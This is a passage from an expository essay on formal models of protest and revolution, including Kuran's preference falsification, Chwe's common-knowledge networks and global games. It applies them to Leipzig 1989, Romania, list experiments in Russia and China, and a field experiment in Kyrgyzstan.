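If S is the share of people expected to side with the opposition, someone joins it when

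F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F and f are the rewards for supporting the opposition and the government, and N is the satisfaction of taking a public position close to one's own. Rearranging gives

N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − S) − F(S).

The left side is the integrity a person gains by openly opposing the government, and the right side is the reputation they lose by doing so. The loss shrinks as the opposition grows, so each person has a threshold, the size of opposition at which they would join.

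Kuran does not specify the shapes of these functions. Suppose, for example, that each side's reward is 50 times its share of the population, and integrity is worth 40 times the closeness of the public position to the private one. The threshold is then 90% minus 80 percentage points times x.

| Private preference, x | Share that must join first |
|---|---|
| 1 (fully with the opposition) | 10% |
| 0.75 | 30% |
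| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 70% |
| 0 (fully with the government) | 90% |

Even the government's most convinced opponents keep quiet until they expect a tenth of the population to oppose it publicly. A country where everyone privately wanted the government gone could therefore support it unanimously in public. The government's most convinced supporters will also denounce it once nine people in ten have done so.

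Preference falsification continues after a revolution, though different people are now hiding their views. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments so often turn on their own supporters. The new leaders know that some of the crowd joined only because joining had become safer than staying loyal to the old regime, and that those people could desert them for the same reason. In Iran, the new regime executed or imprisoned thousands who had risked their lives demonstrating against the Shah.

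The integrity term also makes people switch at different times. Without it, everybody in the example would have a threshold of 50% and the whole country would change sides together, roughly as Tullock's rebels do. The Shah's supporters instead left him gradually, and some held out at great risk even after his fall.

None of this requires each participant's risk of punishment to fall as numbers grow. The rewards that Kuran described in 1989 were mostly social, such as camaraderie and a sense of importance. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) does quote him as writing elsewhere that a dissenter's chance of persecution falls as the opposition grows. But social rewards and falling risk both produce thresholds, so a revolution that fits the model isn't necessarily evidence that safety in numbers drew people in.

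### Ten people

The best-known example in *Now out of Never* is a society of ten people whose thresholds, as percentages of the population, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

The person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government openly, which puts the opposition at 10%. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so it stays there. Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10:

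0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

When she joins, the opposition reaches 20%, which is enough for the third person to join. That makes 30%, which is enough for the fourth. This continues until the opposition reaches 90% and only the last person is still loyal.

Now suppose the third person's threshold had been 30 from the start:

0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

The same unpleasant encounter leads the second person to join the opposition, but nobody else follows, so it stops at two people. Before the encounter, both societies had one dissenter and nine apparently loyal citizens, so an outside observer could not have told them apart.

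The arithmetic is the same as in Granovetter's riot, but here it also matters that the revolt outlasts its cause. If the ministry apologized and the second person's threshold went back to 20, she would still have no reason to leave an opposition of nine. Opposition of 90% was already an equilibrium in the original society, and one more dissenter would have been enough to reach it.

Average discontent is a poor guide to whether a society will revolt. Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, eight have thresholds of 20 and the last has a threshold of 100. The average threshold is 26, compared with 46 in the society that revolted, yet only one person dissents. Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly's finding that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was uncorrelated with mass discontent. He faults theories that predict a correlation for assuming that a group will act if each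 of its members wants change.

### Why a country close to revolt looks calm

Kuran uses a series of graphs to show how a country can approach revolution while public support for the government stays unanimous. At first, most people privately lean toward the government. Even if everyone expected 70% to join the opposition, only 20% would, so no revolt could last. Private opinion then shifts, creating a tipping point at 50%. If people expect more than that to join, the opposition settles at 80%. When the opposition becomes better able to reward its supporters, perhaps with foreign money, the tipping point falls to 20%, and beyond it everybody joins.

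He proposed a measure of this hidden change, which he called revolutionary potential. It is the size of the swing a revolution would bring minus the size of the push needed to start it, both as shares of the population. It is 0 in the first stage, 0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5) in the second and 0.8 (1 minus 0.2) in the third.

If the tipping point disappears, so that revolt will start by itself, only one equilibrium is left and the measure drops to zero. The measure is therefore zero both in a country where revolution is impossible and in one where it has become unavoidable.

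Crowds that appear loyal convince rulers that they are safe and opposition leaders that they are on their own. Ordinary people know only their own views and perhaps those of a few relatives and friends. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, quotes a former Nazi on opposition under Hitler: "How would anybody know what somebody else opposes or doesn't oppose?" Kuran points out that anyone who conducted a private poll would bear the burden while most of the benefit went to others, which is Olson's free-riding problem again.

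In Kuran's model, growing anger is not enough to start a revolt, because even the angriest people may stand to lose too much reputation by going first. He gives much of the credit for starting the revolts in France and Iran to governments that relaxed their repression. The Shah, hoping to get ahead of President Carter's human rights campaign, gave the press more freedom and allowed some open trials, which made criticism safer and showed people how much of it there was.

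Petrograd in February 1917 is a more revealing case because the initial crowd formed almost by accident. Many residents were queuing because of rumors of a food shortage. A large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women were leaving their factories early to march for Women's Day. Many of these people were already in a crowd before they had to decide whether to defy the Tzar. Participation then grew, and the dynasty fell within four days.

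### Leipzig, autumn 1989

St. Nicholas Church in Leipzig, East Germany, hosted a gathering of this kind. It held prayers for peace every Monday, which gave people a lawful reason to assemble. Hall (2000), in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, traces the crisis of that autumn to Hungary's refusal to send back East German tourists who would not go home. About a thousand people gathered outside the church on September 4, and a week later police arrested dozens of people there. The marches then grew quickly.

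| Monday | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|
| September 25 | 5,000–8,000 |
| October 2 | 10,000–20,000 |
| October 9 | 70,000 |
| October 16 | 110,000–120,000 |
| October 23 | 200,000–300,000 |
| October 30 | 300,000 |
| November 6 | 400,000 or more |
| November 13 | 150,000–200,000 |

These are rough estimates, and the largest may well be too high. Leipzig had only about 530,000 inhabitants, although people also came in from elsewhere.

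October 9 was the turning point, and the marchers had good reason to expect bloodshed. The Chinese army had killed demonstrators in Beijing in June, and East German leaders had publicly approved. Police had beaten protesters in several cities two days earlier, on the state's fortieth anniversary. A local newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander who promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary, and there were rumors that hospitals were setting aside beds and blood. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were standing by.

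That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur, two other public figures and three local party officials issued an appeal for calm. About 70,000 people marched. Local commanders had no clear order from Berlin to attack, and they decided to let the marchers pass. Erich Honecker, who had led the country for eighteen years, lost his post nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on November 9.

Safety in numbers explains part of this. If the police could arrest a thousand people, each marcher's risk would have been about one in six in a crowd of 6,000 and one in seventy in a crowd of 70,000. But people were also afraid that troops would shoot, and a larger crowd might have made that more likely. Slee makes this objection to all models of this kind, noting that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. He suspects that people may join large protests because they matter more.

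The timing of the growth supports some of his doubts. Turnout rose from several thousand to 70,000 while the danger of a massacre seemed to be increasing. It reached several hundred thousand after the government had shown that it would hold back, when a small march would probably have been much safer too. The later growth is therefore weak evidence for dilution, although it fits a fall in the chance of a crackdown. The growth before October 9 is a better test, but without a record of what marchers expected that night, it is hard to say how much of their courage came from numbers.

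### What a crowd reveals

In 1994, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann gave a different explanation of the Leipzig protests. In her account, people know how the government has treated them but not how it has treated others. Because protesting is risky, a large turnout is credible evidence that many others have had bad experiences. People who learn from the turnout that the government is worse than they had thought withdraw their support, and if enough do so, the government collapses.

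Suppose that under a government that is rotten throughout, 60% of people have had a bad experience with officials, and under a mediocre one, 40% have. Someone who at first thinks the two equally likely, and then has one bad experience, should put the chance that the government is rotten at 60%. If they then learn that three strangers are protesting because of their own bad experiences, the chance rises to about 84%. If the three are instead lifelong dissidents who would protest against any government, it stays at 60%.

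That gives one way to distinguish Lohmann's explanation from one based on falling risk. A thousand dentists spread the risk of punishment as well as a thousand dissidents do, but their turnout reveals more about public discontent. In Lohmann's theory, the effect of a crowd also depends on the turnout people expected. A crowd of 70,000 strengthens the movement if they expected 20,000 and can weaken it if they expected 100,000. If the number of arrests is fixed, each marcher's risk of arrest is the same in both cases.

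The drop in turnout on November 13 also favors Lohmann's account. Marching had never been safer, so the risk account alone cannot explain why more than half of the crowd stayed home. If people marched to show what they thought of the government, they had largely done so. However, the Wall had just opened, which met a central demand and gave East Germans something else to do. Anyone who cared about results therefore had less reason to march, whatever they had learned from earlier crowds.

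The two explanations are hard to separate completely because Lohmann, as Slee notes, also assumes that there is safety in numbers. Leipzig supports the claim that information mattered in addition to risk, but it doesn't show that information alone could have been enough.

### Governments that did not shoot

Slantchev and Matush (2016), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, make a more basic objection, that both theories leave out the state and so don't explain why the government didn't disperse the first small protests before a cascade could begin. They argue that the East European governments still had large security forces that obeyed orders, but chose not to order them to act in 1989. East German police and Czechoslovak forces broke up demonstrations when told to, and Soviet troops fired on protesters in Lithuania.

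Specialists had noticed economic stagnation and falling consumption, and by the mid-1980s some were forecasting popular upheaval. Yet in May 1988 intelligence services still thought a serious challenge to communist control was unlikely, because they expected governments to use force, as they had in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. On this view, the surprise in 1989 was that the rulers held back. Hidden discontent doesn't explain why the police let the crowds grow, though it can explain why they grew so fast.

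Slantchev and Matush propose that a ruler may give up repression deliberately. Unless repression can deter all but the most extreme opponents, it may keep the ruler's own supporters off the street while the opposition comes out anyway. Ending repression puts the regime at risk, which gives those supporters a reason to defend it. The ruler is betting that enough of them will, and in their model the rulers who take this bet are relatively confident.

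In 1993, Rasma Karklins and Roger Petersen applied the logic of thresholds to the regime as well as to the protesters. Students, workers and other groups watched how many people were demonstrating before deciding whether it was safe enough to join. Party officials and police officers had a similar problem, since defending a government is dangerous when one's colleagues are about to abandon it. An officer who gives the order to fire may be honored if the regime survives but prosecuted if it falls. Officials' loyalty can therefore have a tipping point too, and a large crowd may matter mainly because it makes them doubt one another.

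### Romania

Romania is harder for these theories to explain. Hall calls it the only country in the Soviet bloc where street protests played a major part in the regime's collapse and the regime used substantial violence to stop the protests. More than 1,100 people died, most of them after the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fled.

At first sight, Romania looks like an extreme example of preference falsification. A party congress unanimously re-elected Ceaușescu in late November 1989, about a month before he fell. That June, Radio Free Europe had counted thirteen independent organizations in Bulgaria but only two in Romania, and the names of those two groups' leaders were not publicly known. The December protests began with a small event, an attempt to evict a Hungarian pastor from his parish in the city of Timişoara. Hall adds that officials had grown complacent because Ceaușescu seemed to have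 total control, so they were badly prepared for the protests.

But earlier open dissent had not spread. In the spring of 1989, six former senior communists criticized Ceaușescu in a public letter. Few Romanians rallied to them, partly because the six blamed the dictator and his circle for a system they had themselves helped to run. Individual intellectuals also spoke out, with little effect on the rest of society. Evidently the effect of early dissent depended on who dissented, which a threshold model leaves out if it only counts participants.

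The violence is a bigger problem for the theory. Security forces shot demonstrators in Timişoara on December 17, and within days the protests had grown and spread to Bucharest. If people compare the risk of protest with the discomfort of pretending to support the regime, the shootings should have kept many of them at home. The killings may well have also made pretending unbearable, but then a massacre can either raise or lower people's thresholds for protesting, and the theory gives no way to predict which.

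Hall finds support in Romania for the idea that people act on what they expect others to do, and he applies it to regime members as well as protesters. He also finds that prior organization, the state's response to protest and the army's defection mattered, and concludes that no single theory explains what happened. Some observers doubt that the events in Romania were a revolution. *Uncivil Society*, a book about 1989, records the common view that they were either a coup or a genuine revolution that somebody stole. Private preferences do not determine who ends up in power in either version.

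### Testing a theory of surprise

If Kuran is right, a country on the brink of revolt looks the same as a contented one. Slee objects that preference falsification can be diagnosed only after an uprising, so it can explain any outcome. If people revolt, they had been hiding their discontent, and if they don't, either they were content or nothing triggered a revolt. He asks what we could learn from the theory about Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy, where no internal uprising succeeded. People there may have believed in the official ideology, or they may have hidden their opposition to the end.

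What people say after a revolution doesn't settle whether they had been hiding their discontent, because they then have new reasons to misrepresent their views. Kuran reports that many Iranians who had rushed to join the Shah's party later said they had resented it, but he warns in a note that servants of a fallen regime have a strong incentive to say this. The same doubt applies in democracies. Sunstein has recently heard people say that they never liked diversity programs and could not admit it until now. Some may have hidden their views before, and others may be adjusting them to suit the new climate.

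Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, maintained that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. A forecaster could refute this claim by repeatedly predicting the timing of revolutions correctly. In the same symposium, the sociologist Randall Collins argued that prediction was possible with the right theory and good data, and pointed to his own forecast of the Soviet Union's demise. But forecasting that a state will weaken over some decades is much easier than predicting the month in which mass protests will break out. In a later survey, *The Logic of Revolutions*, Kuran and Romero (2019) still argue that revolutions are typically unforeseeable because key influences on the decision to join are unobservable.

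The theory also has implications that don't depend on surprise: revolts can follow a relaxation of repression, the old regime's keenest supporters will be the last to leave it, and people will afterwards exaggerate how early they turned against it. These are easier to check, though other theories could also explain some of them.

Slee also complains that models of this kind give little attention to organizations, shared identity and symbols because these are hard to put into equations. Kuran does give leaders a large role. They publicize hidden discontent, change people's private views and make joining more worthwhile. Khomeini used strikes and demonstrations to show how many people opposed the Shah, and he persuaded very different groups that they would be better off under an Islamic regime. Government workers had a further reason to strike, since they could expect punishment if the revolution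 succeeded while they were still loyal. But Kuran treats political skill as a talent that some people happen to have, and he hardly mentions the unions, churches and parties that train and protect leaders. This omission may matter less for Leipzig, where the sociologists Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern surveyed residents after the revolution and found that personal networks had done more than opposition groups to bring people into the streets.

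### Measuring hidden opposition

One answer to Slee is to measure private opinion before a revolt. East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig had done this with anonymous questionnaires. Its surveys showed young people's attachment to the state falling sharply in the late 1980s, but the authorities kept the results secret. Hidden discontent could therefore be distinguished from contentment, at least by people with access to the results.

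More recently, researchers have used *list experiments*, which measure a sensitive opinion without asking anyone to admit to it individually. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many of them apply. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% of people hold the sensitive view, but nobody can tell which ones. This secrecy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about twelve percentage points either way.

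Results from Russia show how hard these estimates are to interpret. Timothy Frye and colleagues used the method in early 2015 and found support for Vladimir Putin within ten percentage points of what people told pollsters directly. When they repeated it between late 2020 and mid-2022, his support appeared to be ten to twenty points lower than in the polls. But placebo lists, whose items gave people no reason to lie, also produced low estimates, apparently because some people undercount when a list is longer. On balance, they concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

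In China the gap was much larger. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50% to 70% in list experiments. They also estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime. Undercounting of the kind found in the Russian placebo results could make this gap look larger than it is, but would probably account for only part of it.

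Even a perfect list experiment would measure only private preferences, but a threshold also depends on what a person expects to suffer for dissenting and how much pretending bothers them. Small differences in thresholds can also change the outcome greatly. In Kuran's example of two ten-person societies, a ten-point difference in one person's threshold left one society with nine dissenters and the other with two. A survey with a twelve-point margin of error could not detect that difference.

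Publishing a good estimate of revolutionary potential could also make it wrong. Kuran hoped in 1989 that polling methods then being developed in Germany might make it possible to track this potential, but he pointed out that announcing a high figure could set off the revolution or prompt the government to prevent it.

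## What people must know about one another, from the 1990s to 2025

People may react differently to the same poll depending on whether they read it privately or hear it announced in public. Suppose ninety of the hundred colleagues in the letter example would each sign if at least fifty others did, and all must decide by noon without seeing who else has signed. If a pollster emails this result to each colleague separately, all hundred know there is enough support. But a colleague who doesn't know whether anyone else got the email can't count on the others to sign, and may well not sign either. A single email showing all hundred addresses would remove that doubt.

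Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, uses the difference between visible and blind copies of an email to illustrate *common knowledge*, a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. He also imagines two co-workers at opposite ends of a crowded bus. An acquaintance on the sidewalk shouts an invitation to both of them to come for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. The woman at the back sees her colleague look up, so she knows he heard the shout, but she can't tell whether he has seen her. He may not know that she heard it too, in which case he will stay on the bus, so she stays on as well. If they make eye contact, the invitation becomes common knowledge and both get off, without having to reason through each level of who knows what.

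### Four people who would act if three did

Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, asked how much of this knowledge people can get from talking to their friends. In his model, a person's threshold includes that person, so someone with a threshold of three needs two others to take part. He assumes that friends tell each other their thresholds truthfully, that everyone decides at the same time, and that people act only if they are certain that enough others will.

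Four people, Ann, Bob, Carla and Dan, all have a threshold of three. They sit around a square table, and each has talked only to the neighbors on either side. Ann has talked to Bob and Dan, so she knows of three willing people, including herself. That is enough for action, but she knows nothing about Carla, who sits opposite. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Carla may be someone who would never act.
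2. In that case Bob, who has talked to Ann and Carla but not to Dan, knows of only two willing people, himself and Ann. He will stay home.
3. Dan, who has talked to Ann and Carla but not to Bob, will stay home for the same reason.
4. Ann therefore can't be sure of either of them, and she stays home too.

The other three can reason the same way about the person opposite them. Nobody acts, although all four are willing and each knows that at least three are.

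Now suppose Dan had talked to Bob rather than to Carla. Ann, Bob and Dan have all talked to one another. Each knows that the other two are willing and that those two know this about each other, so all three act. Carla, who has talked only to Bob, stays home. There are four conversations in both cases, and Ann and Dan each talk to two people in both, but the arrangement has changed from what Chwe calls a square to what he calls a kite.

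Knowing that others are willing to act does not help one person if the others know nothing. In a three-person version where each will act only if at least one other does, two people tell the third that they are willing but learn nothing about anyone else. The third knows that all three would act together, but the other two don't know whether anyone would join them, so nobody acts.

The result for the square depends on people demanding certainty. Suppose a person who takes part gains 10 if at least three people act and loses 40 if fewer do, and each person plans to act if both neighbors are willing. If Carla is willing, all four act, but if she isn't, Bob and Dan stay home and Ann acts alone. Ann should therefore act if she thinks there is more than an 80% chance that Carla is willing.

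The four could also keep talking. In Chwe's model, news travels one link per period, so after a second period everyone at the table knows about everyone else, and all four act. Or they could each sign a pledge that binds them only if three people sign. But a delay of one period may give an authority enough time to break up the group.

Common knowledge makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it, because everyone staying silent is also an equilibrium. Chwe assumes that a group with several equilibria reaches the one with the most participation. His model therefore identifies groups that could act together, though some of them might not.

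### Close friends and acquaintances

The kite works because friends of friends are also friends. Granovetter had called such ties strong links, as opposed to the weak links between acquaintances, whose friends mostly don't know each other. News spreads faster through weak links. Chwe drew two networks of thirty people, each of whom hears from three others. After four rounds of passing on news, people in the strong-link network have heard from about a third of the group, and people in the weak-link network from nearly everybody.

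Doug McAdam found that applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi, were more likely to take part if they had a strong link to another potential participant, while weak links made no difference. This suggests that getting people to protest takes more than spreading news, since acquaintances should otherwise be better at it than close friends.

In Chwe's model, when everyone has the same threshold, each person needs a group of that size whose members all know about one another. Close friends quickly form small groups of this kind, but a large group has to include much of the network, which weak links between acquaintances reach sooner. Close friendships therefore help a revolt more than acquaintances do when each person needs only a few companions, and less when each person needs many.

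The Freedom Summer evidence fits this explanation but also fits others. McAdam thought close friends simply have more influence. When he and Ronnelle Paulsen took account of membership in organizations such as religious and civil rights groups, the effect of strong links disappeared. Chwe replies that membership and close friendship may both be signs of belonging to a group whose willingness to take part is common knowledge. He suggests a better test based on Opp and Gern's survey in Leipzig. They asked people whether their friends had joined the demonstrations, and could also have asked whether those friends knew each other.

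Two-way conversation also makes Granovetter's riot less fragile. Chwe considered thirty people, two at each threshold from 1 to 15, where a person with a threshold of 1 will act alone. If the two people with a threshold of 1 are replaced by people with a threshold of 2, nobody goes first in Granovetter's model and the revolt never starts. But two people who each need one companion can start together if they have talked. According to Chwe, the earlier finding that a revolt is very sensitive to its first few participants depends heavily on the assumption that communication never goes both ways.

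This weakens the claim that participation can't start by itself, though how much depends on how many people have to talk to one another. In the letter example, when the value of signing runs evenly from 0 to 25, nobody will sign alone. But if the twenty-eight keenest colleagues sign together, each expects to lose 17.9, and even the least keen of them values signing at 18, so they could start the letter without any outside push. They would first have to find one another and trust that none of them will tell the employer.

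*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) shows that the smallest networks able to support joint action sort people into stages, from initial adopters to late adopters, so not everybody has to be in the first group. People at each stage need to know about the earlier stages and need common knowledge among themselves. In an earlier version of the 1999 paper, Chwe found that scattering the people who are most ready to act across the network can help, but that too much scattering does harm.

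Jackson (2016) finds that a population may manage to revolt if people know very little about one another or a great deal, but that knowing about just a few others can make universal inaction the only equilibrium. For example, suppose a revolt needs 60% of the population, and people believe, but aren't sure, that about 70% are willing. If they learn nothing more, all the willing people might turn out. But if each of them asks one other person at random, about 30% of them will find that person unwilling. If those 30% drop out, only about 49% of the population is left, which is too few. Anyone who foresees this will stay home, including those who found the other person willing.

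Siegel's *Social Networks and Collective Action* likewise finds that the effect of weak ties depends on people's motivations and the shape of the network in more complicated ways than earlier work had recognized. How many contacts someone has is therefore a poor guide to whether they will protest.

### Rituals, broadcasts and bread

A hundred people can't all make eye contact with one another, but they can attend the same meeting. Chwe argues that rallies and ceremonies matter partly because everyone present can see that everyone else is paying attention. Inward-facing circular seating makes this easier. Repetition also helps because a listener who hears a line several times can be more confident that others have heard it.

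Broadcasts can let people who never meet know that others are receiving the same message. During the 1996 Republican primary, callers working for Bob Dole's campaign telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson said the calls mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Even if the wording was the same, a voter who answered the phone had little idea how many others had been called, while a television viewer knows that others are watching.

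Chwe tested this idea on advertising. Some products are more attractive if other people buy them too, as the Macintosh computer was in 1984, when nobody would write software for it unless it had enough users. He found that the makers of such products tend to advertise on popular shows and pay more per viewer to do so. But his sample was mostly beer and other products aimed at men, and he concedes that the result may be peculiar to beer drinkers.

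Rulers also have reason to care about what is public. When Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977, major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Customers could tell that their own bread had changed but not how many other people had noticed.

Prisons have a similar problem. A guard in a central tower can watch every cell. But if the tower is open, every prisoner can see when the guard's back is turned, and knows that the others can see it too. Joseph Ragen, who ran Stateville prison in Illinois from 1936 to 1961, stationed extra guards elsewhere in the cell houses for this reason.

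Authorities use public events too, because whether people obey, like whether they revolt, can depend on what they expect others to do. If each person obeys because they expect everyone else to, a parade that displays mass loyalty gives them all a reason to go on obeying. But assembling a crowd is dangerous for a ruler, because the crowd can act against the ruler's purpose. Chwe cites Michel Foucault's account of public executions at which spectators, brought there to be frightened, sometimes freed the condemned man.

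### An experiment in Kyrgyzstan

Unlike these examples, the field experiment in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a message from the effect of knowing that others have received it. The experiment involved 5,201 women in 150 villages in rural Kyrgyzstan. About 92% of them wanted women to be more active in politics, but on average they guessed that only 56% of people in the country agreed, and that their neighbors would guess 51%. *Norms, Beliefs, and Networks* (Khan and Sonnet, 2026) found a similar pattern in 37 communities in Pakistan, where people expected norms to be more hostile to women's political participation than people's beliefs actually were.

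In an experiment in Kyrgyzstan, interviewers told each woman one of two expert estimates, chosen at random, that either 1 in 10 or 7 in 10 people wanted women to be more active in politics. These were the lowest and highest answers from a survey of thirteen social scientists. The interviewers also told a random half of the women that many of their neighbors had received the same information. The researchers call this *mutual knowledge*, which is weaker than common knowledge because it adds only that a woman knows her neighbors know.

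A few days later there was a village meeting about a community grant program, and the organizers kept sign-in sheets. About 17.5% of the women attended.

| Estimate the woman heard | Attendance if she heard it privately | Effect of learning that neighbors had heard it too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 support | 19.3% | −3.6 points (p = 0.006) |
| 7 in 10 support | 17.6% | −1.4 points (p = 0.31) |

Private information changed women's beliefs about local support but had no clear effect on their attendance. Those who heard the higher estimate raised their guess about support by about four percentage points relative to those who heard the lower one. After statistical adjustment, their attendance was 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

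Mutual knowledge shifted the gap in attendance by 3.0 points in favor of the women who heard the higher estimate. (The table implies a slightly smaller shift because the researchers estimated its two rows separately.) The p-value is 0.098, above the usual 0.05 cutoff, so this result is weak evidence that mutual knowledge makes information more effective.

Almost all of the shift came from women who stayed away. Women who learned that their neighbors had also heard of low support were less likely to attend the meeting. Learning that neighbors had heard of high support did not raise attendance, even among women for whom this news was better than expected. The experiment therefore supports the idea that expectations about others can keep people silent, but it provides no evidence that correcting those expectations gets people to act.

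The effect on attendance didn't carry over to training sessions or grant applications in the following months. The researchers had not expected it to last, because women in the same village had heard contradictory estimates and could compare what they had heard.

Esenaliev and colleagues think that fear of social punishment explains the result. Ten to twelve months later, they asked 3,760 women how they would react to others who attended such a meeting. Women told to imagine that they opposed female activism were 1.1 percentage points more likely to say they would punish attendees if the rest of the village also opposed it. The increase is small, but the starting point was less than half a percent. When asked what form punishment would take, women mostly chose scorn, and only 6% of answers involved economic penalties.

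The experiment therefore tested social disapproval, not punishment by the state. An NGO and a village committee organized the meeting, the government was encouraging women to enter local politics, and nobody risked arrest. Greater numbers also did not dilute the punishment, since a village can probably disapprove of forty women as easily as four. People who face the police might respond more strongly to learning what others know, or they might pay it little attention because the danger is the same whatever others know.

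### Airing grievances and naming a meeting place

The women in Kyrgyzstan stayed home when they learned that others had heard discouraging news. *Communication Technology and Protest* (Little, 2016) argues that social media can have the same effect on protest. Little separates two problems. In political coordination, people must decide whether to protest without knowing how many others dislike the government enough to join them. In tactical coordination, those who want to protest must settle on a time, place and method.

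In his simplest model, a citizen who protests receives

q − k(t − v)²,

where q is how unpopular the government is, t is the tactic the citizen chooses, v is the tactic other protesters choose, and k is the cost of being out of step with them. Staying home is worth zero. The citizen doesn't know q or v. The best available tactic is the one the others seem most likely to choose, and the expected cost of protesting is then k times the variance of the citizen's estimate of v. The citizen protests if the expected value of q is at least as high as this cost.

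Suppose that k is 2 and that q is equally likely to be 2 or 8, so the citizen expects q to be 5. If the variance is 3, the loss from protesting is 6, and a citizen who knows nothing more about the government stays home. If a post about the meeting place cuts the variance to 2, the loss falls to 4 and the citizen goes.

News about the government's popularity can make protest more or less likely. A citizen who learns the true value of q protests half the time, whereas without that news the citizen would never protest at a cost of 6 and always protest at a cost of 4. In general, Little shows that making it easier to air grievances raises the chance of protest if protest was unlikely and lowers it if protest was likely. A version with many citizens, who gain more from protesting when others join, gives similar results.

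New information sometimes reveals that a government is more popular than its opponents thought, though people tend to notice the cases where it reveals that a government is hated. Little uses this to explain why studies of the media have reached different results. Russians who were active on Facebook and Twitter after the 2011 parliamentary elections believed there had been more fraud, while access to West German television did not make East Germans think worse of their own government.

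Better information about tactics helps a protest except when it is already huge, typically with more than two-thirds of citizens taking part. The people still undecided by then tend to want an unusual time, place or method, and better information shows them how few others share their preferences. Few protests come close to that size.

Posts are also poor evidence of how many people will turn out. Anyone who plans to protest wants company and so has a reason to exaggerate their anger, whereas people in Chwe's networks always tell the truth. Jackson, like Lohmann, treats turnout at a risky protest as better evidence, and argues that when social media can't show how many people are willing to act, a mass protest before a revolt can.

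Little's model implies that blocking messages about where and when to meet nearly always reduces protest. Blocking complaints helps the government only if it is less popular than people think. If it is more popular, open criticism would discourage its opponents. Citizens in the model also take into account the censorship they know about, so a censor gains less from hiding complaints than the number of deleted posts would suggest.

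Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that China heavily censored references to collective action while leaving much criticism of the government alone. Little considers this consistent with his model, but it fits only partly. If protest in China is unlikely to begin with, the model implies that criticism makes it more likely, so a censor who cared only about preventing protest should delete criticism too. He mentions other reasons to allow criticism: everyday complaints may take more resources to censor, and they help leaders find out how local officials are performing.

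A government can also disrupt tactical coordination without deleting anything. If it circulates several false times and places, people who want to protest can't tell where the others will be. During the Venezuelan protests of 2014 and 2015, government supporters flooded social media with unrelated posts, which could make a real call to meet harder to find.

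## Which outcome to expect when nobody is sure, 1993 to 2013

Threshold models don't determine which of two stable outcomes will occur. When signing the letter is worth 10 to each of the hundred colleagues, nobody signing and everybody signing are both equilibria. Granovetter avoided the choice by assuming that every riot starts with nobody taking part, and Chwe by assuming that a group reaches the equilibrium with the most participation. But if all hundred colleagues must decide by noon, with no earlier list of signers, they can't work out from the payoffs which outcome to expect.

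One way to predict the outcome is to assume that nobody knows the payoffs exactly. A *global game* is a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different private estimate of the payoffs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that such a game with two players and two choices has only one outcome when the errors in the estimates are tiny, even if it would have two equilibria if the players knew the payoffs exactly. In 1998, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to large numbers of traders deciding whether to sell a currency. Their *Global Games* (2000) then set out a general method for large groups.

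### How a small doubt settles the outcome

Morris and Shin begin with two investors, whose payoffs also fit two people deciding whether to protest. Suppose protesting is worth v to each of them. The police arrest anyone who protests alone, which costs that person 100, but do not arrest two who protest together. If v is known and lies between 0 and 100, both protesting and both staying home are equilibria. If v is above 100, each would protest even alone, and if it is below 0, neither would protest even with the other.

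Now suppose that each person has only a private estimate of v, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10, and no other information about it. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Anyone whose estimate is below 0 stays home, whatever the other person does.
2. Someone whose estimate is 10 sees a 24% chance that the other's estimate is below 0. That means an expected loss of at least 24 from protesting, so this person stays home too. The same is true of anyone with an estimate below about 15.
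3. Since people with estimates below 15 stay home, anyone with an estimate below 25 does better to stay home as well. Further steps raise the cutoff to 31, 36 and 40, and it keeps approaching 50.
4. At the other end, anyone whose estimate is above 100 protests. That makes protest worthwhile for people with estimates above 85, then 75, 69, 64 and 60, and this cutoff also approaches 50.

This reasoning eliminates every rule except protesting when one's estimate is above 50. Someone whose estimate is exactly 50 thinks the other person's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is an even chance of being arrested alone. The expected loss is 50, equal to what the protest is worth. If the typical error were 1 instead of 10, the reasoning would take more, shorter steps, but the cutoff would still be 50.

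This can produce a bad outcome even when nobody has much doubt about the payoffs. If v is 30 and the typical error is 1, both people are practically certain that a joint protest would benefit them. They stay home anyway, because each has to consider what the other thinks they will do, and this chain of reasoning leads back to someone who would never protest.

In the earlier threshold example, colleagues also valued signing differently, but everyone knew how the values were spread, and several equilibria remained. Here, people don't know whether their own estimates are high or low compared with everyone else's, and this ignorance removes one of the outcomes.

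### The standard model of regime change

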